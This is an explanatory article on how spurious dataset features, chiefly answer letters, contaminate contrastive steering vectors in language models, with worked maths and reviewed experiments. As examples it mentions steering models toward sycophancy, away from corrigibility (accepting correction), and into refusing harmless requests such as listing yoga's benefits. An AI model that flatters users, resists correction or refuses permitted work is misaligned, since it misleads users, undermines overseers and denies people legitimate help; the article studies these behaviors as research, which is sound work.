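# Spurious dataset features in contrastive steering vectors

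## What is a contrastive steering vector, and when is a feature in it spurious?

A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, to change its behavior without retraining it. To make a contrastive steering vector, researchers run the model on examples that show a behavior and examples that do not, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Researchers have built such vectors for honesty, refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and many other traits.

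Subtraction keeps every consistent difference between the two sets of examples, which may include more than the behavior. If the examples on one side are longer, sound more cheerful or always end in the letter A, the vector can also capture that difference.

### Layers, activations and logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, the model computes a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, called an activation. Researchers treat each activation as a vector in a space with that many dimensions, so they can add activations, subtract them and compare them by angle.

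The model is a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current activation, adds the result to it, and passes the sum to the next layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last token of a prompt can reflect everything before it.

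After the final layer, the model converts the activation into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding a vector at a middle layer changes what the later layers compute, and therefore changes the logits.

### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

The standard way to make a contrastive steering vector is contrastive activation addition (CAA). Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) and tried it on seven behaviors in Meta's Llama 2 models. One of these was corrigibility, the willingness to let humans correct or change the system. A typical corrigibility question describes a plan to make the model speak in more slang and asks whether the model consents, with option (A) for yes and option (B) for no.

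1. Make two prompts from the question. Both contain the full question and both options. One ends with the answer letter A, the other with B.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the activation for the non-corrigible answer from the activation for the corrigible one.
4. Do the same for every question in the dataset (290 of them for corrigibility, 1,000 for sycophancy) and average the results.

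Write $q_i$ for the $i$-th question, $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ for the answers that do and do not show the target behavior, and $h_\ell$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ at the answer token. The vector is then

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(q_i, y_i^+) - h_\ell(q_i, y_i^-)\right].$$

To steer, the researcher adds the vector back at the same layer during generation, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

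$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behavior and a negative $\alpha$ should weaken it. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at a strength of +1, and 0.45 at −1. Steering also affected free text. The 7-billion-parameter model agreed to authorize a change to a more formal tone when the vector was added and declined when it was subtracted.

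The two prompts differ only in the final answer letter, but the activation at that letter seems to carry the stance on corrigibility that the model is about to defend. Attention connects the letter to the text of the option it stands for. When Rimsky and colleagues let the model continue writing after a given letter, it typically justified that answer, even where it would normally have taken the other side.

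Rimsky and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, add it only at the last token. Tan and colleagues also introduced a common way to score the vector's effect. They measure the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to +1.5, then fit a straight line through the averages. The slope, called steerability, is negative when the vector pushes the model away from the behavior it should promote.

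### The questions and their answer letters

Much of the data for this work comes from Anthropic's model-written evaluations, released in 2022. The collection has 1,000 questions written by a language model for each of more than 100 categories of behavior and opinion, with one answer to each marked as matching the behavior. *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking* gives an example from the power-seeking category, a question about whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human double-checking. The matching answer, B, proposes to start the same day. Rimsky and colleagues drew most of their questions from a human-written companion set on advanced AI risks and from the sycophancy sets, and had GPT-4 generate new questions for hallucination and refusal. Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets, most of them from the model-written part.

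The two prompts in a pair differ by a single token, the letter that stands for the chosen answer. Rimsky and colleagues argue that this format cancels confounding variables, which is true for the text before the letter. But because the letter also changes, each subtraction contains two differences, consenting minus refusing and A minus B. If the corrigible answer were A in every question, averaging over any number of pairs would not separate them.

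The original paper does not make clear how the letters were assigned in the data used to build the vectors. Its printed examples have the target answer at A for corrigibility and sycophancy and at B for refusal and hallucination, but one or two examples per behavior are too few to show whether the letters balance within a dataset. The paper reports random letters for two benchmarks used to test the steered models, MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), but describes no such step for the data behind the vectors. The authors knew that the letter affects the activations, since they note that the activations always separate into an A group and a B group, whatever the behavior.

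The lead author had recommended this precaution in *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets* (Panickssery, 2023), a post published under another surname, which advises randomizing which letter stands for the option the user would agree with. Tan and colleagues followed that practice for the letters and, where the options were "Yes" and "No", for those words too, to avoid extracting a vector for one token against the other. That worry is realistic, since Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found CAA effects that followed the extraction letters.

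### Subtracting two unpaired averages

The two sides of the contrast do not have to share their questions. For the best-known unpaired vector, the refusal direction, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, collected 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. The harmful set came from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, and three similar sources. The harmless set came from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted:

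$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_\ell(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_\ell(t).$$

There is no answer letter at which to read the activation, so they read it at the fixed tokens that a chat model's template places after the user's instruction. Each of these token positions gives one candidate vector per layer, and they chose among the candidates using another 32 prompts of each kind. Adding the chosen vector made chat models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses a simpler version of this method, with 450 prompts from AdvBench and 450 from Alpaca, and rescales the difference to length one.

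A CAA vector is also one group mean minus another, because an average of differences equals the difference of the averages. But in CAA both means are taken over the same questions, so the topic, wording and length of the questions are the same on both sides. AdvBench and Alpaca have no prompts in common, so any property on which they differ on average can enter $r$, whether or not it is related to harm.

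Refusal shows how much the choice matters, because both groups built a vector by that name from different contrasts. One of the questions Rimsky and colleagues used asks how to plagiarize an essay without detection. Both sides of the pair contain that question, and only the chosen answer changes, from advice on rewording to a refusal. Arditi and colleagues changed the request and included no answer. The first vector contrasts refusing with complying. The second contrasts requests that a safety-trained model tends to refuse with requests that it tends to grant, a difference that closely tracks both refusal and harmfulness.

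### Spurious features, artifacts and off-target shifts

A *spurious feature* is a property that differs between the two sides of the dataset but is not part of the target behavior. A property that both sides share to the same degree, such as English when every prompt is in English, is not spurious because the subtraction largely removes it.

An *artifact* is what a spurious feature leaves behind in the vector. In the simplest picture the two contributions add up:

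$$v = v_{\text{target}} + v_{\text{artifact}}.$$

This is an idealization. The formula for $v$ yields only the sum, so we can't tell from the numbers in $v$ which part came from the behavior and which from the letter A.

An *off-target shift* is a change that steering causes in a behavior it was not meant to change. The shift appears in the model's output, and it is not enough on its own to show that the vector contains an artifact. When Rimsky and colleagues added their sycophancy vector to the 13-billion-parameter model, its average score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.60 to 0.57, a drop they note is small. They had predicted a fall because they expected a more sycophantic model to go along with misconceptions it predicts the user holds. If that explanation is right, the drop comes from sycophancy itself, and a vector free of artifacts would have caused it too.

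The definition of a spurious feature is easy to apply to an answer letter but harder to apply to politeness in a sycophancy dataset. If the sycophantic answers are consistently more polite than the others, the politeness could be an accident of how someone wrote the data or part of what sycophancy is.

Researchers define sycophancy in different ways. In Anthropic's datasets, the sycophantic answer is the one that fits the user's self-description. In an item in the same style, a user named Harjit professes a deep commitment to Sikh principles and asks which of two statements the assistant agrees with more. The sycophantic choice affirms Sikh teachings. Both statements are courteous, and tone plays no part in the definition. But the system prompt that Rimsky and colleagues wrote to elicit sycophancy describes an agreeable assistant "that makes others feel good", and by that standard a warm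 tone matters at least as much as agreement.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) divides sycophancy into sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, and contrasts both with genuine agreement. Anthropic's more recent working definition, quoted by Willison (2026), covers whether the model pushes back, holds its position under challenge, speaks frankly and keeps its praise in proportion to the merit of an idea. Under this definition, excessive praise is sycophantic but ordinary courtesy is not, since a reply can thank the user and still tell them they are wrong.

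A practical test is to imagine examples where the feature occurs without the behavior, or the behavior without the feature. For sycophancy, these could be a polite reply that contradicts the user and a curt reply that endorses the user's false belief. If sycophancy means putting agreement above honesty, only the curt reply is sycophantic, and politeness is a spurious feature of any dataset in which it differs between the positive and negative examples. If sycophancy includes flattery, some of the politeness is part of the target behavior, and removing it would leave the vector incomplete.

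Agreement causes a similar problem. Panickssery warned that an evaluation should also check whether a model agrees with *correct* statements, because otherwise a model could become less sycophantic by contradicting users who are right. The same problem can arise in the extraction data if the user is mistaken in every question. Agreeing is part of sycophancy, but the subtraction then cannot separate agreeing with a falsehood from agreeing in general.

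Whether a feature is spurious thus depends on the definition of the target behavior, which cannot be derived from the activations. Two researchers could compute the same sycophancy vector and disagree about how much of it is spurious because they define sycophancy differently. They would still agree that answer-letter features are spurious, since no one defines sycophancy in terms of answer letters.

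## Why does averaging over many pairs keep some incidental differences?

Averaging over many pairs cancels differences that change direction from pair to pair, but a difference that leans the same way in most pairs remains, even after adding more pairs of the same kind. A small model with one target feature and one spurious feature, the answer letter, lets us calculate how much remains. Its lengths are hypothetical, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

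### A model with a target and a letter

Suppose the activation at the answer token depends on only two things: whether the answer shows the target behavior, and whether its letter is A or B. Let $T$ be the change in the activation from a non-target answer to a target answer, and $L$ the change from B to A. When the target answer is A, the subtraction gives $T + L$. When it is B, the letter changes in the opposite direction and the subtraction gives $T - L$. The difference for pair $i$ is therefore

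$$d_i = T + c_i L,$$

where $c_i$ is $+1$ if the target answer is A and $-1$ if it is B. If $p$ is the share of pairs with the target answer at A, the $c_i$ average $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$, and the steering vector is

$$v = T + (2p - 1)L.$$

The second term is the artifact. It depends on the imbalance between the letters, not on the number of pairs. If the target answer is A in 60% of pairs, averaging over a thousand pairs leaves the same artifact as averaging over a hundred.

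Suppose $T$ has length 1, $L$ has length 10, and the two are at right angles. The squared length of $v$ is then $1 + 100(2p-1)^2$. The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity between $v$ and $T$, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Position of the target answer | Length of the letter part | Letter's share of squared length | Cosine with $T$ |
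|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 99% | 0.10 |
| A in 60% of pairs | 2 | 80% | 0.45 |
| Random, 100 pairs | about 1 | about 50% | about 0.7 |
| Random, 1,000 pairs | about 0.3 | about 9% | about 0.95 |
| A in exactly half | 0 | 0% | 1 |

Even with a nearly balanced 60/40 split, four fifths of the vector's squared length comes from the letter, because we assumed that $L$ is ten times as long as $T$. There is some reason to expect a large $L$, since in the data of Rimsky and colleagues the split into A and B groups was always present, but a split by behavior appeared only about a third of the way through the layers. Their plots don't give a ratio of lengths, though, and later measurements suggest that 10 to 1 is too high.

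The same reasoning applies to unpaired groups. If a spurious feature changes the activation by $F$ and appears in a fraction $q_+$ of the positive examples and $q_-$ of the negative examples, the artifact is $(q_+ - q_-)F$. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as ways the two sides often differ, but it presents them as a reason for concern, not as a measurement.

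In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how closely steering vectors align with topic. They took ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench and sorted the instructions into five topic groups. They then built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single group. They computed each vector as the mean for the target concept minus the average of the means for all concepts. With the skewed data, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length pointed along the topic.

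Steering also got worse, with the benchmark score falling from 0.565 to 0.306. The score combines expression of the concept, instruction-following and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2. When Xenos and colleagues used the topic labels to delete the topic direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583. The topic component therefore accounts for the loss, at least for a skew this strong.

The subtraction does not distinguish the target feature from other features that differ. *No Training Wheels* (2025) uses this to correct biased classifiers. It takes the difference between the means of groups that belong to the same class but differ in a confounding variable, and treats the result as the direction of the bias.

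### Random letters and exactly balanced letters

Assigning the letters by coin flip makes the artifact zero on average across many possible datasets, but any single dataset rarely has an exactly even split. The average of $N$ random signs has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.1 for 100 pairs. A typical split is 55 target answers at one letter and 45 at the other. If the letter part $L$ is ten times as long as the target part $T$, this split leaves a letter part as long as $T$, which may point toward either A or B.

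Adding pairs reduces this residue slowly. For the 290 corrigibility questions that Rimsky and colleagues used, assigning the answer letters at random would leave a letter component of about 0.6 in the model, or a quarter of the vector's squared length. Reducing that share to 1% would take roughly 10,000 pairs, whereas balancing the letters exactly would remove the letter component with only two.

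There are several ways to get exact balance. The simplest is to fix the count in advance and shuffle only which questions get which letter. Another is to use every question twice, with the options in both orders, as *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does when it averages matched answer-letter contrasts over the AB and BA versions of 300 questions per dataset. A researcher with an unbalanced dataset can also average the A pairs and the B pairs separately, then take the midpoint:

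$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(T + L) + (T - L)\right] = T.$$

This works for any split that contains both letters, although a small group gives a noisy mean.

All three remedies assume that the letter changes the activation by the same $L$ in every question. If the effect has a different value $L_i$ for each question $i$, a balanced dataset leaves the average of $c_i L_i$, which may not be zero. Using both orders of the same question should bring the two effects closer together, but it also swaps the positions of the options in the text. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether balancing the letters removes the artifact from the vector, and a later section covers them.

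### What more pairs remove

Real pairs also differ in ways that have no consistent direction. One question is about slang and the next about shutting the model down, and the activation difference will vary with the subject. Adding a term $e_i$ for everything peculiar to pair $i$ gives

$$d_i = T + c_i L + e_i.$$

If the $e_i$ are independent and average zero, their contribution to $v$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Rimsky and colleagues had this benefit in mind when they argued that hundreds of diverse pairs reduce noise compared with an earlier method that used a single pair. Their argument holds for the $e_i$ but not for $(2p-1)L$, which stays constant as $N$ grows.

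Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly the average stabilizes as pairs are added. For each of 36 of Anthropic's model-written datasets, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs in Llama 2 7B Chat, then drew 25 random subsets at each size tested, from 15 to 150 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity between the subset vector and the reference vector was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

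A vector can stop changing as more pairs are added and still contain an incidental difference. If the letters are skewed, the subsets and the reference share the skew, and the estimates converge on $T + (2p-1)L$. A large $L$ that always points the same way would even speed up convergence, because the constant part of each difference would be larger relative to the noise.

### Features that always occur together

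When every target answer is A, every difference equals $T + L$. Weighting the pairs differently or discarding some of them still gives a multiple of $T + L$. Nor can the data determine where $T$ ends and $L$ begins. For any vector $u$, the alternative parts

$$T' = T + u, \qquad L' = L - u$$

have the same sum and fit every pair equally well.

At least without noise, a single pair with the target answer at B is enough to separate $T$ from $L$. The A pairs give $T + L$ and the B pair gives $T - L$, so half their sum is $T$ and half their difference is $L$. Separating the two features requires some examples that combine them differently, and no calculation on the A pairs alone can replace those examples.

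Swapping the answer letters takes a line of code, but separating features of meaning can be much harder. In every corrigibility question printed in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), the user asks to change the model's goals, and the corrigible answer grants the request. Even with the letters swapped, the corrigible answer is still the one that says yes. Separating corrigibility from a general readiness to say yes would take questions in which the corrigible answer is a refusal, for instance when a user asks the model to resist correction by its developers.

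### Would another extraction method avoid the problem?

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares mean subtraction with two other common ways to turn contrast pairs into a vector. One uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the data vary most. The other trains a classifier to distinguish positive from negative activations and uses its learned weights as the steering vector.

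They prove that the mean difference is optimal in a specific sense. Among all fixed vectors, it minimizes the average squared distance between the shifted negative activation and its positive partner:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h^+ - h^- - v \rVert^2.$$

The proof sets the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero, which happens only when $v$ equals the average of $h^+ - h^-$. The positive activations in the formula also encode the answer letter. If most of them encode A, a vector that also moves activations toward A gets closer to them than a vector containing only $T$. The theorem therefore shows that the mean difference best summarizes the training pairs, including their artifacts.

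Applied to the two-feature model without noise, the methods give these directions:

| Method | Target answer at A in half of pairs | In 60% | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | $T$ | $T + 0.2L$ | $T + L$ |
| First principal component of the differences | $L$ | $L$ | undefined |
| Classifier after one training step | $T$ | $T + 0.2L$ | $T + L$ |
| Classifier trained to convergence | $T$ | $T$ | $T + L$ |

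PCA does worst when the letters are balanced, which is the case where the mean difference does best. The differences are then $T + L$ and $T - L$. $T$ is the same in all of them, so only the letter varies, and the first component is purely $L$. Im and Li make the general point that the direction of highest variance need not be the shift from negative to positive. If the shift is identical in every pair, there is no variance and no first component.

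Software packages run different versions of PCA. *EasySteer* (2025), a steering framework, offers PCA on the differences and a version that first subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members. In the second version, a constant shift does count as variance because the positive members lie on one side of the midpoint and the negative members on the other. If every target answer were at A, this version would recover $T + L$. With balanced letters, it would still return $L$ whenever $L$ is longer than $T$.

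The classifier may have an advantage because training can change its direction after the first step. Im and Li show that the first step, starting from zero weights, points exactly along the mean difference and so contains the same share of the artifact. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports a similar result for a simplified neural network, which initially learns a spurious feature at a rate proportional to the imbalance $2\alpha - 1$, the counterpart of $2p - 1$ here. In the 60% case, a classifier that relies on the letter gets the minority pairs wrong, and correcting those errors reduces the weight on $L$, eventually to zero if there is no noise. When every target answer is A, there are no such errors to learn from.

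It is uncertain how far this happens in practice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the direction from a logistic regression classifier with the mean difference for two traits in two models. The cosine similarity for compassion was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen, and for honesty it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. The positive and negative activations overlapped most for honesty in Qwen. In the other three cases the two directions were nearly the same, so the classifier would have kept most of any large artifact in the mean difference.

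Im and Li also tested the methods on seven behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, all at layer 13. In multiple-choice questions, the mean difference performed best for every behavior. For corrigibility, it gave the target letter an average probability of 86%, compared with 79% for the classifier and 64% for PCA on the differences. In free text, the mean difference produced the largest gap in GPT-4's ratings between adding and subtracting the vector for four behaviors, and the classifier did for the other three. One of those three was corrigibility, where the classifier's gap was 7.58 points and the mean difference's was 2.28.

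In Im and Li's plot of the corrigibility data, the positive and negative activations differ along a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector, which fits the account of PCA given above. Im and Li did not check whether that vector encodes the letter, so this account remains a plausible guess. The multiple-choice scores also don't show how much of the mean-difference vector is artifact, because the held-out questions come from the same datasets as the training questions, and any letter skew shared by the two sets would raise the score.

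On test questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, adding the mean-difference vector lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviors, by 7 to 53 percentage points. Im and Li attribute this to the objective, which fits a shift for negative examples without accounting for its effect on positive ones. A letter artifact could also contribute by lowering the probability of target answers labeled with the other letter.

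Two vectors can have similar effects on behavior but different contents, so comparing their effects is not enough. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a mean-difference vector and a PCA vector for sentiment in Llama had a cosine of −0.54, but their behavioral effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The effects would also be similar if neither vector did much.

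### Does agreement among the pairs indicate a clean vector?

A researcher can look at how well the individual differences agree before averaging them. Braun and colleagues call this directional agreement. It is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the final vector:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(d_i, v).$$

A value near 1 means every pair points in almost the same direction, and a value near 0 means the pairs have little in common with their average.

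Braun and colleagues computed this agreement for 36 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering moved the model the wrong way. Steering had this opposite effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model does not represent the behavior by a coherent direction.

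High agreement means that the pairs share a direction, but that direction can come from a consistent artifact as easily as from the target behavior. In the two-feature model with exactly balanced letters, the vector is pure $T$, but agreement is only 0.10 because each difference is mostly a letter part that cancels in the average. Agreement rises to 0.22 when 60% of target answers are at A. When all of them are at A, agreement is 1 and the vector is almost entirely letter.

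Braun's comparison of prompt formats gives some empirical support for this caution. Besides the usual format with an answer letter appended, Braun tried pairs in which an instruction before the question encouraged the behavior on one side and discouraged it on the other. Every question in a dataset used the same two instructions, so their wording differed consistently between the two sides. These pairs agreed with each other far more closely than pairs in the usual format, and for most datasets, vectors from as few as ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the reference vector. But these vectors steered no better than those from the usual format.

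The agreement among those pairs may therefore have come partly from the instructions themselves. Braun does not draw this conclusion. Another possible explanation is that all the test questions used the usual answer format, which may have favored vectors extracted in that format. Braun also cautions that agreement and steering success are correlated, and that both could result from a coherent representation of the behavior inside the model.

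The same data allow a rough check on the hypothetical 10-to-1 ratio. Braun divided the length of the individual differences by the length of their average. This ratio is at least 1 and grows as more of the differences cancel. It was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable, compared with 10 in the model with balanced letters. If the letters in Braun's data were close to balanced, $L$ was at most about 1.7 times as long as $T$ at a ratio of 2, and about 3.9 times as long at a ratio of 4. With random letters over 250 pairs, the letter would then account for at most about 1% of the average's squared length at a ratio of 2 and 6% at a ratio of 4. Randomization may thus be adequate for many datasets of this size, but a persistent 60/40 skew would raise those limits to 11% and 38%.

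Braun and colleagues found a second predictor, the discriminability index $d'$, which is the gap between the positive and negative activations along the steering vector, divided by their spread. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used it to choose the layer for steering, with five behaviors and three newer models. In multiple-choice tests, trying only the three layers with the highest $d'$ recovered a median of 97% of the improvement from the best of 22 layers. In free text, the median was 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens the activations came from. But an activation's position along the vector did not reliably predict whether steering would work on an individual free-text response.

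$d'$ takes little compute and is a useful guide to where steering will have an effect. Like directional agreement, though, it can't distinguish a difference in letter from a difference in behavior, because activations that always differ in their letter are also well separated. Detecting the artifact requires test questions in which following the letter and following the behavior lead to different answers.

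## Does the vector follow the answer's letter or its meaning?

Gao and colleagues computed steering vectors from questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then tested the frozen vectors on new questions in which the letters had different meanings. On their main dataset, the vectors pushed the models mostly toward the old letters. On one of the other datasets, the vectors pushed more toward the answers with the original meaning, and one of the four models often followed the meaning too. Keeping each letter's meaning fixed in the questions used to compute the vectors is the worst case for this artifact.

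### How the letter gets into the vector

The questions come from *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of about 155,000 social norms. Annotators received a setting and a behavior and described circumstances in which people would expect the behavior, accept it or be surprised by it. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. Gao and colleagues paired scenarios that share a setting and a behavior, so the scenarios in each pair differ only in the circumstances.

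Both prompts in a pair end with the same question, the same three options and the word "Answer:". Gao and colleagues read the activation at that point. In the original CAA method of Rimsky and colleagues, the prompt ends with the chosen letter. Here the prompt doesn't include that letter, but it can still affect the vector because the model is about to write it. If the model judges both scenarios correctly, it is about to write C in the chef's case and A in the engineer's. The difference between the two activations then combines "expected rather than taboo" with "C rather than A".

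In the two-feature model, each of these differences is $T + L$, so their average over the pairs (up to 2,048 per vector) is also $T + L$.

A label and an answer can also be correlated unintentionally. In the logic problems of *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), for example, when the models succeeded on contradiction items, they had almost always answered "contradiction".

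### Meaning, identifier and row

In the original questions, the label "expected" always appears beside the letter C in the third row of the list. If steering makes C more likely, any of the three could be the cause. Gao and colleagues separate them by changing the labels, reordering the rows, and replacing the identifiers A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. They treat C, Z and 3 as counterparts because each comes third in its series.

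Their worked example uses the vector from taboo to expected and this answer list:

| Row | Identifier | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | normal |
| 2 | X | expected |
| 3 | Y | taboo |

A vector that follows meaning should raise X, which now stands for expected, relative to Y, which stands for taboo. One that follows the identifier should raise Z, the counterpart of C, relative to X, the counterpart of A. And one that follows the row should raise Y, now in the third row, relative to Z in the first. If $\Delta s$ is the change that steering causes in an option's log-likelihood, the three effects are

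$$\text{meaning} = \Delta s(X) - \Delta s(Y), \qquad \text{identifier} = \Delta s(Z) - \Delta s(X), \qquad \text{row} = \Delta s(Y) - \Delta s(Z).$$

For this list the three add up to zero, so a vector cannot do well on all of them at once.

### Reassigning the letters

The simplest test keeps the letters A, B and C in the same rows and changes only the labels beside them. Gao and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they computed three vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected) and tested each on 512 pairs whose combinations of setting and behavior were not in the training data. They added each vector once, at the last token of the prompt, about three quarters of the way through the layers.

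They also subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of the same length, to account for the disturbance that adding any vector causes. *SteerCheck* (2026), a protocol for auditing steering claims, notes that researchers often call a vector specific to a concept once it outperforms random vectors. A vector containing only the letter difference could also outperform them, so comparing letter with meaning is more informative.

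The table gives averages over the four models and three vectors. The letter effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the old target letter minus the change for the old source letter. The meaning effect is the same difference for the letters that now stand for the target and source labels.

| What A, B and C stand for | Letter effect | Meaning effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 0.00 |
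| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 3.00 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 3.17 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | 4.04 |

These are natural logarithms, so an effect of 4.63 multiplies the ratio between the two letters' probabilities by about 100. Anyone who tested the vectors only with the original letters would have seen this large gain and could easily have credited it to the social norm. After remapping, the letter effect kept 65% to 89% of its size, while the meaning effect ranged from about half its original size to below zero.

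A shift between letters alone can produce the negative values, so they don't mean that the vectors contain the opposite of the norm. Suppose the taboo-to-expected vector only raises C and lowers A by the same amount. If A now stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, the meaning effect is the change in A minus the change in B. A fell and B did not move, so the meaning effect is minus half the letter effect. The same happens with the other two vectors, and with the other mapping in which all three labels move.

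When only two labels are swapped, this bias cancels across the three vectors, so those three mappings give cleaner estimates. The average effect is 3.6 for the letter and 0.9 for meaning. These sum to 4.5, close to the 4.63 measured with the original letters. When every label moves, the same additive model predicts 3.2 for the letter and −0.9 for meaning, and the observed averages are 3.0 and about −0.7.

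By this rough estimate, letters account for about four fifths of the original gain. The estimate assumes that the two parts add and that the option outside the contrast stays midway between the other two. It also includes any effect of row position in the letters' share, because A is always in the first row in this test.

### Separating the letter from its row

Gao and colleagues separated letter from row by crossing the six label assignments with the three sets of identifiers and all six row orders, giving 108 conditions for each vector. Across these conditions, every identifier carries every label and occupies every row equally often. A vector that affected only the choice of identifier would therefore have an average effect of zero for both meaning and row.

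The next table shows results for all of these conditions without subtracting the random vectors, so its values are not comparable with the 4.63 above.

| Model | Meaning effect | Identifier effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the identifier effect is at least two and a half times as large as the meaning effect, and the row hardly matters. In Qwen, meaning has the largest effect, but the identifier and the row also have considerable effects.

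Qwen did favor the letter over the meaning when Gao and colleagues ran a version of the simpler test at several layers. This is compatible with the result from the 108 conditions. In the simpler test, each letter stays in its row, so the identifier and row effects reinforce each other, and the identifiers always come from the training questions. The 108 conditions separate identifier from row and include two sets of identifiers that were not in the training questions.

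Replacing A/B/C with other identifiers weakened the effect in every model. In Mistral, the identifier effect fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3. In Gemma, it fell from 3.36 to 0.28 with X/Y/Z and 0.42 with 1/2/3. Qwen kept more than half of its effect with X/Y/Z, falling from 2.66 to 1.55, but fell to 0.43 with 1/2/3. Most of the artifact seems tied to the letters A, B and C, and a smaller part carries over to identifiers in the same position in another series. Gao and colleagues caution that this carryover does not show that the models represent an abstract notion of "third identifier".

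The models might have followed the old letters because they misunderstood the new answer keys. To check this, Gao and colleagues asked each unsteered model questions such as which identifier means taboo, and kept only the combinations of labels and identifiers for which it answered at least eight of nine questions correctly. This left 62 of 72 combinations, and including the other ten did not change which effect was larger in any model.

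The norm questions were hard. Unsteered accuracy averaged between 47% and 51%, compared with 33% for guessing. Ziems and colleagues report that third-party evaluators judged only about half of the original annotations fully correct, so some of the errors may come from the data. But the pattern also held on 309 pairs that the models answered correctly under all six A/B/C mappings. On these pairs, the identifier effect was 1.46, which was 0.43 larger than the meaning effect, so confusion about the task can't be the main explanation.

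### Later layers carry more of the letter

Gao and colleagues then repeated the letter test with vectors from four depths, each rescaled to the length of the vector at 75% depth. For this and the other location tests, they used a different scale: the change in the target option's probability minus the change in the source option's. A value of 0.10 means the gap between the two probabilities moved by 10 percentage points.

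| Depth in the model | Effect with original letters | Letter effect after remapping | Letter effect minus meaning effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | 0.208 |

At half depth, the vectors followed the answer's meaning more than its letter and still produced almost 80% of the best effect with the original letters. A researcher who chose the layer by that effect alone would pick 75% depth, where the letter effect is strongest. Using an earlier layer may therefore be a precaution that sacrifices little of the steering effect, although the depth at which the letter begins to outweigh the meaning differs by model. The vectors for Llama and Mistral already followed the letter more at 62.5% depth, while those for Qwen and Gemma did so only at later layers.

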